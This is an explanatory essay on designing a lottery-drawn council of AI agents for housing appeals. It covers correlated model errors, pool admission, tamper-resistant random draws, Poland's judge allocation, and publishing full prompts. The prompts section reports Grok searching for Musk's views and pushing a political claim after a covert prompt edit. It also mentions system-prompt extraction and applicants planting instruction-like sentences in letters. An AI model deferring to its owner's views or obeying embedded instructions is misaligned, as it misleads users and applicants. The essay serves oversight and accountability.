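| Hossain and colleagues | Those six and five small open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

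By the same measure, Kohli's human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8. When the nine models voted, they were right on 72% of the sentence pairs, while independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps.

The number of effective votes depends on how it is measured. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that a panel of 32 judges was worth about two votes by this measure but as many as 6.5 by another. More effective votes also don't always mean better decisions. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the majority vote of the three frontier models from different companies was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. All these tests had a reference answer, which many doubtful appeals lack.

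Still, studies that measure shared mistakes in other ways also find that models tend to err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This is partly because a surprising event surprises every forecaster, but the usual figure for people is only 0.1 to 0.3.

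Suppose 18 of the 20 agents in a lottery's pool would refuse an appeal for the same mistaken reason. No panel of five could then contain three that would grant it, so every possible draw would refuse. Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on about 29 of those 319. Drawing a panel by lot from the nine couldn't have changed the answer on any of the 319.

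Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each drew a model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, but the others gained nothing from the 20 separate draws.

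Some kinds of variety in the pool can help, but rewording the prompt adds little. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), taking five votes from one small model instead of one raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. But choosing models from different companies may not be enough. Among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at 0.42 across companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. The small models were also much less accurate, so an authority that wants variety may have to accept some weaker agents.

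### Who may enter an agent

The authority can restrict entry to the pool in several ways. The table shows how each would affect the earlier attack, assuming that the original 20 agents come from different model families and that somebody tries to add ten near-copies of one granting agent.

| Admission rule | Chance of a granting majority | Who holds the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The head decides | 81% | The head of appeals |
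| Anyone may enter an agent that passes a published test | 81%, if the copies pass | The test's author, and whoever enters the most agents |
| One agent per model family | 50% | Whoever decides what counts as a family |
| Near-copies share one agent's weight | 50%, if the measure detects them | Whoever picks the measure of similarity |
| Two opposed parties fill ten places each | 50% | The two parties, and whoever named them |

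A published test stops the head from leaving out an agent just because of how it votes. The test might have each candidate decide 200 closed appeals. But whoever writes the test picks those appeals and sets the pass mark, and if the "correct" answers are the officials' past decisions, the test will favour agents that repeat them. A high pass mark also makes the pool more uniform. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models are, the more alike their mistakes, even after allowing for shared developers. Open entry by itself doesn't limit copies, so a tenants' group or a software supplier could flood the pool with them, as the head could before.

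Limiting each developer or model family to one entry stops the easiest kind of copying, and outsiders can easily check it. But it is hard to decide where one family ends and another begins. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, and both would have been allowed under a limit based on a register of developers. Somebody must also decide whether a company that adapts another company's open model gets its own entry. And if the head writes the personas, they can tell 20 unrelated models to think like a budget officer, so the limit has to cover prompts as well.

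Weighting avoids the need for a sharp line between copies and originals. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) developed such weights for social media, where a campaign may post one claim in a thousand wordings. Given a measure of distance between posts, the method links all posts closer together than a cut-off and groups those with exactly the same links. In the simplest version, each group gets an equal share of the weight, divided among its members. The method then averages the results over many cut-offs. The influence anyone gains by adding near-copies has a limit that doesn't depend on how many they add.

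A council could apply the idea by drawing five groups and then one agent from each. The original agent and its ten copies would together have the same chance as any single agent, and the chance of a granting majority would return to 50%. An attacker would have to produce agents that really differ. Berriaud and colleagues don't specify the distance measure, but say that people should choose it transparently and by agreement. For agents, a natural measure is how often two of them vote differently on closed appeals. But all competent agents vote alike on clear appeals and would look like copies, so the measure should use doubtful appeals. Whoever selects those appeals can influence which agents lose weight.

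Giving opposed parties, such as the authority and a tenants' association, ten places each makes copying agents pointless, because each copy takes up one of the party's own places. This works without a theory of how similar two agents are. However, each party has every reason to nominate agents that always vote its way. If both do, the pool splits ten to ten and the draw decides every appeal like a coin toss. Nobody can steer the result, but an applicant with a strong case does no better than one with a weak case. Requiring nominees to pass a test or letting each party strike some of the other's nominees would reduce this problem. People already on the priority list, who move down when an appeal succeeds, would still have nobody to nominate agents for them.

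Opposed nomination combined with a modest test seems the best of these rules for a housing authority, since neither party can fill the pool alone or has to trust the other's definition of a copy. Whichever rule it adopts, the authority should publish the pool and the agents it turned away, with each agent's votes on the same closed appeals. The tenants' association could then use the formula above to calculate how often a random panel would have granted each appeal, and object to the pool before the first draw.

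## Running a draw that nobody can steer or repeat

Once the parties have agreed on a pool, a program must draw five agents from it for each appeal. If the head of appeals runs the program alone, they can discard a panel that looks unhelpful and rerun the program without anyone else knowing.

Suppose the head wants a certain appeal refused, and 30% of the possible panels would refuse it. A single draw has a 30% chance of producing such a panel. Under the private-trial formula, five draws have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of producing at least one.

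| Unseen draws | Chance of finding a refusing panel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

The formula fits a lottery better than it fits prompts, because a fair draw doesn't depend on the draw before it. If the authority has recorded how every agent voted on closed appeals, the head can guess from its members' names which way a panel leans, without running the panel on the appeal.

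There can also be a plausible excuse for a redraw, such as a model timing out or a clerk registering the appeal twice. The procedure therefore has to specify in advance what happens in such cases.

### The steps in order

1. The authority freezes the pool and publishes it as a numbered list, along with any quotas and the program that will compute the panel.
2. It enters the appeal in a public register under the next free number.
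3. It names a public source of randomness that doesn't exist yet, such as the value that a particular service will publish at noon tomorrow.
4. Everybody waits for the value to appear.
5. The program computes the panel from the value, the appeal's number and the list.
6. The authority publishes all of this, so that anyone can repeat the computation.
7. The first result stands, and the rules allow no second draw.

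The program in step 5 can be very simple. Let *R* be the random value, *c* the appeal's number and *i* an agent's number on the list. The program gives each agent a ticket

$$t_i = H(R \,\|\, c \,\|\, i)$$

where *H* is the same kind of hash function that seals a configuration. The five agents with the lowest tickets form the panel. The agent with the sixth-lowest ticket is the first reserve, the seventh is the next, and so on, so a model that fails never makes a new draw necessary. One random value can serve every appeal registered that day, because the appeal's number gives each one different tickets.

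If the panel has to meet quotas, the authority can publish a list of equally likely panels instead, as the organisers of a citizens' assembly can. The *M* panels are numbered from zero, and the program divides *R* by *M* and seats the panel whose number equals the remainder.

The head can regain the power to redraw if the authority takes the steps in the wrong order or leaves one out.

| Departure from the procedure | What the head can do |
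|---|---|
| The list is still open when the value appears | Shuffle it until the program returns a suitable panel |
| Nobody named a particular value in advance | Wait for a convenient one |
| The appeal gets its number after the value appears | Try several numbers |
| The rules don't name reserves | Declare an agent faulty and draw another |

The second of these mistakes is easy to make. If the authority only promises to use "a public random number", and the service publishes one every minute, a head who waits five minutes can choose among five genuine numbers and has an 83% chance of getting a refusal.

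The head could also let the draw stand and then take the appeal away from the council, for example by giving it to a human officer. The public register helps guard against this because every numbered appeal must end in either a decision by the panel or an entry explaining why the panel didn't decide it.

### Where the random value comes from

A public beacon publishes a new random value at fixed times. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that issues 512 random bits a minute. The institute signs each value and includes a hash of the previous record, so it can't alter an old one without detection. But it produces the values alone, so users have to trust that nobody there chooses them or leaks them early.

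The League of Entropy, a group of organisations, runs a beacon called drand that spreads this trust among them. Each member holds a share of a secret key, and a minimum number of members must cooperate to compute each round's value. A smaller group can neither compute it early nor change it. If enough members colluded, they could compute future values, though they couldn't choose them, because the key and the round determine each value. They could then tell a head of appeals which panel to expect while the head could still change the list.

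An authority that would rather not explain cryptography to applicants could use the next national lottery draw to choose the panel. A lottery in which players pick six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, and a pool of 20 agents has 15,504 possible panels of five. Each panel would correspond to 901 or 902 lottery results, so the panels' chances would be close enough to equal. A share price would be a worse choice because someone with enough money can change its last digit.

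The parties can also generate the random value themselves by a method called commit-and-reveal. Suppose the authority, the tenants' association and the ombudsman each choose a secret number from 0 to 99. If they announced their numbers in turn, the last to speak could choose the total. So each first publishes a salted hash of its number, and they reveal the numbers only after all three hashes are public. They then add the numbers and keep the last two digits, so 37, 85 and 64 add up to 186 and give 86. As long as one party chose its number at random and kept it secret, every result is equally likely, even if the other two conspire. A real draw would use much larger numbers.

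The last party to reveal still has an advantage. If the ombudsman goes last and the others have revealed 37 and 85, only the ombudsman knows that the result will be 86. The commitment prevents the ombudsman from changing 64 to another number, but not from claiming to have lost the file. If the others then start again, the ombudsman gets a second draw. If they continue without the missing number, the result is 22, so the ombudsman could choose between 22 and 86. Either way, if 30% of draws would produce the kind of panel the ombudsman wants, the chance of getting one rises to 51%. Two conspirators who reveal last can each reveal or withhold their number, which gives them four results to choose from and raises the chance to 76%.

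A penalty for withholding helps if it exceeds what the appeal is worth to the party. Alternatively, once all the hashes are public, each party can split its number into shares and give them to the others, who can combine them to recover the number if its owner refuses to reveal it. An outside beacon is probably the easiest solution for a housing authority, because it doesn't need the parties' cooperation on every appeal.

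A verifiable random function is useful when the panel should stay secret for a while. It works like a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Given the key *sk* and an input *x*, such as the appeal's number, it returns an output *y* and a proof π:

$$(y, \pi) = \text{VRF}_{sk}(x)$$

Anyone with the matching public key can use π to check that *y* is the only output the secret key could have given for *x*. To anyone without the secret key, *y* looks random until the key's holder reveals it. Some blockchain networks use such functions to let each computer find out privately whether the lottery has picked it and prove it later, so attackers don't know in advance whom to bribe.

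For a council, this could stop applicants from tailoring their letters to the agents on the panel. But the keyholder sees the panel before anyone else. If the head of appeals holds the key, they can compute the panels for the next hundred appeal numbers and delay registering an appeal until an unfavourable panel comes up. If they can choose the key after reading the file, they can try many keys. The authority would have to publish the public key early, give the secret key to somebody outside the appeals office, and include a future beacon value in *x*. It would also need a rule for a keyholder who refuses to reveal, who has the same advantage as the last party in commit-and-reveal.

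### How Poland draws its judges

Poland has used a computer lottery to assign judges since 2018, and most of the arguments about it have concerned the process around the draw. A law of July 2017 introduced allocation by lot, and the justice ministry built the program, known by its Polish initials as SLPS. The ministry disclosed the algorithm only after a court fight that ended in 2021. An expert then objected that outsiders still couldn't check the data that went into the program, where its random numbers came from, or how officials used a control labelled "exclude from the draw". Someone could use any of these to steer a case, even if the published algorithm is fair to every judge on its list.

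The minister openly sets some of the data. Judges with certain other duties take only a percentage of their division's average caseload. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Członkowie nowej KRS będą mniej pracować w macierzystych sądach* (2026), the minister Adam Bodnar raised the percentage for members of the National Council of the Judiciary from 25% to 80% in October 2024. His successor, Waldemar Żurek, planned to restore 25% for the council's new members, and a judge complained that ministers were using the rules as an instrument. The regulation, Dziennik Ustaw's *Rozporządzenie Ministra Sprawiedliwości z dnia 17 lipca 2026 r. zmieniające rozporządzenie* (2026), took effect on August 12 and sets a minimum of 25%.

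Suppose a division has 17 judges, one of whom sits on the national council, and the odds are proportional to these shares. The council member's chance of receiving a new case is 0.25/16.25, or 1.5%, with the lower share and 0.8/16.8, or 4.8%, with the higher one. So a minister can triple a judge's odds without changing the generator. These changes were public and covered a whole category of judges, so they would be far less useful for steering one case than an unpublished exclusion on the morning of a draw.

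A dispute about 100 cases at the Warsaw Regional Court brought the system before the European Union's Court of Justice. The program had assigned the cases to a judge who later moved to another division. The regional court's college, an administrative body, released the judge from all of them. TVN24's *Sprawa odsunięcia sędzi. Opinia rzecznika TSUE* reports that the judge had asked for this and that the college gave no reasons for agreeing.

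The cases went back into the draw among 17 judges, and one of them, Aneta Łazarska, received 56. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sprawa sędzi Anety Łazarskiej i sądowego totolotka pod lupą Trybunału Sprawiedliwości UE*, Łazarska asked the court's president to share the work equally, but the president refused.

If each case had been equally likely to go to any of the 17 judges, independently of the others, Łazarska would have received about six. The probability of her receiving 56 or more would have been less than one in 10⁴⁰, so the draw can't have been a plain lottery. That doesn't prove manipulation, because a program that makes up for past light caseloads could also send many cases to one judge. To tell the difference, an outsider would need the inputs as they stood at the moment of the draw, so a council should freeze and publish them beforehand.

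Łazarska's court referred the matter to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg in February 2025, where it became case C-159/25, under the invented name Rowicz. The question in *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) has six parts. Among other things, the referring court asked whether a panel was still an independent tribunal established by law if the college had removed the previous judge arbitrarily, a minister's program had picked the replacement, and nobody outside could inspect the program's source code.

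Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advised the Court, gave an Opinion on March 19, 2026. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* sets out the three answers that Spielmann proposed:

- EU law forbids national rules that let a court body take cases away from a judge without criteria for doing so and without stating reasons, even if the judge agrees.
- EU law allows a random allocation system, provided that safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference.
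- The judge concerned needs no separate right to challenge the allocation in court, as long as the parties can raise its lawfulness in their case or the court can examine it on its own initiative.

Spielmann found the fault in the removal, not in the generator. A judge's consent wasn't enough, because it could result from collusion or pressure from superiors. Spielmann also considered the published algorithm and the reports of each draw transparent enough for the ministry to keep the source code secret.

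If a college can remove a judge without giving reasons, it can reject an unfavourable first draw and draw again. This raises a 30% chance of a favourable judge to 51%, even if the generator works perfectly both times. EU Law Radar observes that a draw after an irregular removal "launders the irregularity", since the result looks like chance. Nothing suggests that the Warsaw college wanted a particular judge for any of the 100 cases, but outsiders have little way to find out when the rule requires no reasons.

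Spielmann's view of the source code seems too lenient as a standard for a council. A published algorithm and a report can show which name was drawn and whether it fits the rules. But if the ministry's own server produces the random number, neither they nor the source code can show that it was the first number the server produced. Using a public value that the ministry had named in advance would show that the number wasn't picked from several attempts.

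Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that on October 15, 2026, the Court of Justice accepted the new panel as an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, even though the judge could not challenge the reallocation. The previous judge had asked to be released. The Court also said that the system should follow transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference.

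An earlier judgment, *Sprawa C-197/23, S. (Zmiana składu sądu)* (Dziennik Urzędowy Unii Europejskiej, 2025), had already given parties some protection. It forbids national rules that always prevent an appeal court from checking whether a reallocation broke the national rules. The equivalent for a council would be to let an applicant challenge the draw as part of the appeal.

### Drawing one judge and choosing two

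Poland had meanwhile changed its rules. A regulation of September 29, 2025 kept the draw for the rapporteur, the judge who leads a case, but let the head of a court division choose the other two members of a three-judge panel. According to 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025), the minister, Żurek, argued that drawing all three had caused chaos because one judge could be assigned to several panels and have to run between hearings. He also claimed, citing unnamed IT specialists, that somebody at the ministry had been able to choose which judge got which case. That would be serious if true, but he offered no details and was defending the system's replacement.

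Suppose five of a division's 17 judges would favour one side in a case. If the program draws all three panel members, 130 of the 680 possible panels, or 19%, include at least two of the five. If it draws only the rapporteur, the division head can fill the other two seats from the five every time, giving that side a majority. A rapporteur who knows the case best may well persuade the others, but can't outvote them.

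Żurek answered that division heads would have to follow a clear procedure, which the court's president would write and the college would review. That could work if the procedure left the heads no choice, for example by assigning judges in a fixed rotation, but they would still have discretion if it let them weigh experience or availability. Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025), a critical report, adds that the justice ministry selects the heads of the courts, which puts the executive one step away from choosing the panel.

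On November 12, 2025, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal unanimously held the changes unlawful. The statute requires a draw, and a minister can't replace it by regulation, according to the Tribunal's *The Minister of Justice’s Regulation amending the Regulation* (2025). The minister had also rewritten parts of the text after consulting the National Council of the Judiciary on an earlier draft. The ruling's authority is in doubt. Five weeks later, the EU's Court of Justice found that the Tribunal wasn't independent and impartial because of politicised appointments under the previous government, according to the Associated Press' *Top EU court rules Polish Constitutional Tribunal is not independent* (2025).

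The scheduling problem that Żurek described would hardly affect a council, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. So a head of appeals has much less excuse than a Polish court for filling seats by hand.

A working group in North Macedonia found similar weaknesses around the country's automatic allocation of cases. Staff had allocated some cases manually, and the court had frequently changed the plan that sets out judges' assignments. Both practices can determine which judge gets a case without tampering with the draw. If a court changes its plan so that only one judge is available for a certain kind of case, the program will always pick that judge, and its record will show a normal draw.

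The council's equivalent of such a plan is the list of agents available for each type of appeal. The authority should record every agent it excludes, and why, before the random value appears. Changes to the list should affect only appeals that arrive after them. If the authority allows manual allocation in emergencies, it should publish how often that happens, because frequent use would leave many applicants without the protection of a random draw.

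### GenLayer's lottery of AI models

GenLayer uses a lottery to choose the AI models that decide disputed questions. Its users write contracts that can depend on a judgment, such as whether a piece of work met its description. To make that judgment, the network randomly draws a small panel of validators, which are computers that are each connected to a language model. One validator, the leader, proposes an answer, and the others vote on whether to accept it. A party who objects can appeal to a larger panel.

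Anyone can enter the pool by running a validator and locking up enough of the network's tokens. The owner can lose some of this deposit, called a stake, and so has a reason to make sure the validator follows the rules. The network is also more likely to draw a validator with a larger stake. Suppose the odds are proportional to stake, so that an owner of 30% of all the stake has a 30% chance at each seat. The table gives that owner's chance of a majority on panels of three illustrative sizes.

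| Panel size | Owner of 30% of the stake | Owner of 60% of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 23 | 2% | 84% |

Appeals to larger panels protect users well against an owner with a minority of the stake, but they leave users worse off when the owner has a majority.

Unlike a pool with a seat for every entrant, proportional odds give an owner no benefit from splitting one validator into ten, because each copy has a tenth of the stake. But any attempt to favour small owners weakens this protection. If the odds grew with the square root of the stake, an owner who split a stake into four equal parts would double its combined weight, since 4 × √¼ = 2. A minimum stake limits such splitting, but it keeps out people with little money.

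Each validator's operator chooses the model it runs, so the choice is made by many separate operators, most of whom know nothing about a particular dispute at the time, rather than by whoever wrote the contract. If most operators pick the same cheap model, most members of a panel of 23 are likely to repeat that model's mistakes. Operators who earn more by voting with the majority would have another reason to use the same model as the others.

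The contract's author also keeps control over the question's wording, and the leader has some of the drafter's advantage because the other validators can only accept or reject its answer. Tokens on GenLayer's test networks have had no market value, so behaviour there is weak evidence of what owners would do with a large sum at stake.

A housing authority wouldn't want to sell seats on its council, but it could copy the practice of allowing appeals to a larger panel. An appeal is in effect a second draw that everybody can see. Both sides must be able to appeal, because if only the authority could ask for a second panel, and it was the same size as the first, the 30% chance of a refusal would again become 51%.

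## Publishing the full prompts

A fair draw doesn't control what the chosen agents read. If every prompt includes an instruction to distrust letters from private clinics, it hardly matters which five agents the lottery selects. Publishing the prompts lets applicants and their lawyers find such an instruction and object to it, but only if the authority publishes everything the agents received. Most published prompts leave out much of that material.

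### What the agents received

People who reuse a prompt usually write a template, an instruction text with placeholders that a program fills in for each case. The full text that the model receives is the rendered prompt. Suppose the housing council's template says, "Read FILE. Take account of GUIDANCE. Then vote to grant the appeal, refuse it or send it back." For most applicants, the program replaces GUIDANCE with the authority's public handbook. For one applicant, somebody adds a memo saying that private medical letters deserve little weight. The published template is still accurate, and its hash still matches, but nobody who reads it will learn about the memo.

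Full disclosure therefore needs a record of each appeal as well as a description of the council.

| What to disclose | What someone could hide by leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Each agent's rendered prompt | A memo that only one applicant's agents received |
| The documents each agent retrieved or received, in order | A missing doctor's letter, or a summary in place of the file |
| Tool calls and their results, such as web searches | A search for the head's own views on the case |
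| Messages from other agents | A long argument by the budget officer that the others repeated |
| The order of speaking | Which agent set the direction by voting first |
| The chairing model's prompt, if there is one | An instruction to side with the majority |
| Every discarded run, with the reason | A decision to grant that somebody dismissed as a technical fault |

Nearly all the text in the full prompts is repeated. If five agents answer, read one another's answers and vote again, the program calls a model ten times. If every call includes a 40-page file, the ten prompts total at least 400 pages. The authority can store each document once, list which parts went into each call and in what order, and supply the program that reassembles the prompts.

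A complete record of what the authority sent may still omit some of what the model received, because the company that runs the model can add text. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, the channel that other companies' programs use. GPT-5 gave the right date, although Willison hadn't supplied it, so the model must have received hidden text. Another user extracted what looks like the rest of that text, including a default setting for the length of answers, but Willison couldn't confirm it. An authority should ask its suppliers what they add, and tell applicants if a supplier refuses to answer.

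### What Grok's published prompts left out

The change to Grok's instructions mentioned earlier led its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, to publish Grok's prompts. On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X, including one about a baseball player's salary, with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the broadcaster CNBC reproduced the behaviour.

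According to the company statement that VentureBeat reprinted, somebody had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, bypassing the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and to add extra checks and a 24-hour monitoring team. It didn't say who had made the change or how they had avoided the review. This was the second such incident in three months. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had already blamed a former OpenAI employee for a prompt change in February that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation.

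Publication can expose such changes only if the published prompt matches the live one, and xAI's didn't always. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed several lines in its prompt, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out that this line never appeared in the history of the published files. xAI was updating the files by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new prompt automatically as it went live. The files are also templates, so they don't show what filled the placeholders in any particular conversation.

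In that month's other incident, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own, a behaviour the prompt didn't mention. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this at the first attempt. Asked to pick a side between Israel and Palestine in one word, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's run, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". The Decoder found the same pattern on questions about abortion and free speech, but not on one about the best type of mango.

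The prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy and didn't mention Musk. According to xAI's July 15 explanation, Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis, and published the change.

Users caught this behaviour because Grok displayed its searches. Even a careful reading of the prompt wouldn't have revealed it, so a council has good reason to publish its agents' tool calls.

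xAI's publishing seems to have lapsed since then. In September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, showed that the prompt files had last changed on November 18, 2025. Some of its other projects had changed that same month. The company had meanwhile released Grok 4.5, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports, so the files can't contain a prompt revised for that model. A housing authority could drop a voluntary promise just as quietly. It would bind itself more firmly with a rule that no refusal is valid until the applicant has received the full record.

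### What other developers publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine leading developers and credited only Anthropic and xAI with publishing the system prompts of their deployed models. The other seven include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. But practice can vary within a company, and Mistral did release the source code of its coding tool Vibe, which includes the prompts in separate files.

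Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude web and mobile apps since August 2024. It keeps the old versions with their dates, so outsiders can work out when a sentence appeared. Willison used the archive to list the changes between the prompts for two versions of Claude Opus.

The archive has gaps, and Anthropic acknowledges some of them. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, noted that the tool descriptions were missing, and according to the Future of Life Institute they still were in 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, adds that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for its products Claude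 Code and Claude Cowork. The prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) also lists six kinds of reminder or warning that the company may send the model during a conversation, so the model can receive instructions outside its opening prompt.

A supplier can also alter a prompt on its way to the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation described safeguards against people using the model to help build rival frontier models. These safeguards would be invisible to the user and might work by modifying the prompt, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make them visible (Willison, 2026). A housing appeal wouldn't trigger such a safeguard, but an authority's contract should still require the supplier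 to report any change it makes to the text the authority sends.

The authority has to publish the instructions it gives the council, because the prompts in Anthropic's archive wouldn't help a housing applicant much. A council would normally access its models through the API, which the archive doesn't cover, and most of its instructions would come from the authority.

### What public buyers can demand

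American federal agencies can ask suppliers about system prompts, but they don't have to. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director, requires agencies buying a language model to request at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies that want more assurance may also request system prompts, particularly the parts that tell the model how to answer when information is incomplete or contradictory. They may ask a reseller about prompts it has added. The memo also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling suppliers to disclose sensitive technical data. Its example is model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but a supplier might try to claim the same protection for its prompts.

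A newer contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, took effect on October 19, 2026, and focuses on what a system does. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a supplier whose system retrieves documents or works through several steps must provide an audit trail and a summary of the steps it records. The supplier doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning, and the duties that MeriTalk lists don't include handing over system prompts. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run its own automated tests for bias and truthfulness.

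A summary of a council's steps is a poor substitute for the full record, because it could include that an agent consulted "guidance" but omit the extra memo. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause excludes logs and metadata from its definition of the system's data outputs, so an agency that wants the logs of every run should ask for them explicitly in the contract.

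Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model it covers. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see the prompt.

All these rules help a buyer or regulator inspect a supplier. In the housing example, the head of appeals is the buyer. A rule that requires the supplier to show its prompts to the head doesn't require the head to show the council's prompts to applicants, so the authority needs a separate rule for that.

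### Trained habits and rejected drafts

A model's training can give it habits that don't appear in any prompt, as Grok 4's searches for Musk's views showed. In an earlier, less clear case, tests in April 2025 found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, even though xAI had withdrawn the February instruction and said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using other controls, such as further training. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" to a request that the company be more open about these controls.

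The same could happen on a housing council. One model might give more weight to hospital letters than to letters from private clinics without being told to. A head who can't put this preference into a public prompt can look for a model that already votes that way, so publishing the prompts may shift some of the head's discretion to the choice of models. To detect this, an auditor can give each model two copies of the same file that differ only in the letterhead and compare its votes over many such pairs.

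A prompt also doesn't show why its author chose that wording. The instructions for OpenAI's coding tool Codex forbid it to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons and several other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Willison suggests reading system prompts as lists of things a model did until somebody told it to stop, which plausibly explains the goblin rule. But suppose a council's prompt includes an instruction to treat private medical letters with caution. The author may have been correcting a mistake the agents made in hundreds of closed appeals, or may have tried 20 drafts on one applicant's file and kept the one that led to a refusal.

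The authority should therefore require a log of rejected drafts. For each draft, the log would give the text, the date, the author, the files they tried it on, the results and the reason for dropping it. If the log shows that somebody tried several drafts on a pending appeal, the applicant has strong grounds for objecting.

An entry in such a log is evidence that a trial took place, but nobody can show that the log is complete. The head could paste a draft and an applicant's file into a personal chatbot account at home, and the authority would have no record of it. The authority can require staff to run all trials through one official account and compare the log with the supplier's bills, but this catches only unlogged trials run through that account. A public version history has the same limit, because it shows only the prompts that somebody chose to release.

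Even an incomplete log makes cheating riskier. If the head has to sign the log, leaving out a trial makes it a false statement, and a colleague who knows about the trial can contradict it. Readers would also question a log that shows only one draft of a polished 900-word prompt.

### The case for secrecy

The most serious objection to publishing prompts is that applicants will tailor their letters to the wording. If the prompt tells agents to look for "a risk of deterioration", applicants will soon use that phrase, and those with lawyers will use it most effectively. A dishonest applicant could even include a sentence designed to act as an instruction to the agents.

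Some of this adaptation is desirable. If the law makes deterioration a reason to grant priority, applicants should know that they need to provide evidence of it. It is a problem if the council responds to the phrase without the evidence, and the authority can test for that before it publishes the prompt. It could take 100 closed appeals that the council refused and ask a lawyer who has read the prompt to rewrite each applicant's letter without adding any facts. It would then run both versions through the council several times. If the rewriting changes two results, publication does little harm, but if it changes 30, the authority should fix the prompt whether or not it publishes it.

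Secrecy may also fail to keep the prompt from the most determined people. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in 2025, Willison asked it for its system prompt. Several approaches produced the same text, which suggests that it was genuine. Housing applicants can't question the council directly, but prompts could leak through staff or suppliers, and well-connected lawyers would probably hear about a leak first.

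Developers of AI tests have a better case for secrecy, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how MLCommons, which runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate, keeps reserve sets of prompts so that it can rotate them. In that case, an outside evaluator withholds the prompts from the company being tested. A housing authority that keeps its prompts secret withholds them from applicants, but the head of appeals, whose discretion the authority is trying to limit, still knows them.

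A council can rotate its prompts without keeping them secret. The authority could publish ten prompts that express the same legal test in different words, then draw one for each appeal after the applicant's file closes. Applicants could prepare only for what all ten have in common, which should be the legal test.

Disclosing the prompt after a decision is another compromise, but both early and late disclosure cause problems. Suppose the authority amends its configuration twice a year, so each prompt is used for about 26 weeks, and the first decision under a new prompt comes after two weeks. If the authority publishes the prompt then, later applicants can tailor their letters to it for the remaining 24 weeks. If it waits until it replaces the prompt, somebody refused in January may not see the prompt until summer, long after the deadline for a challenge. The authority would then have to let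 that person reopen the case.

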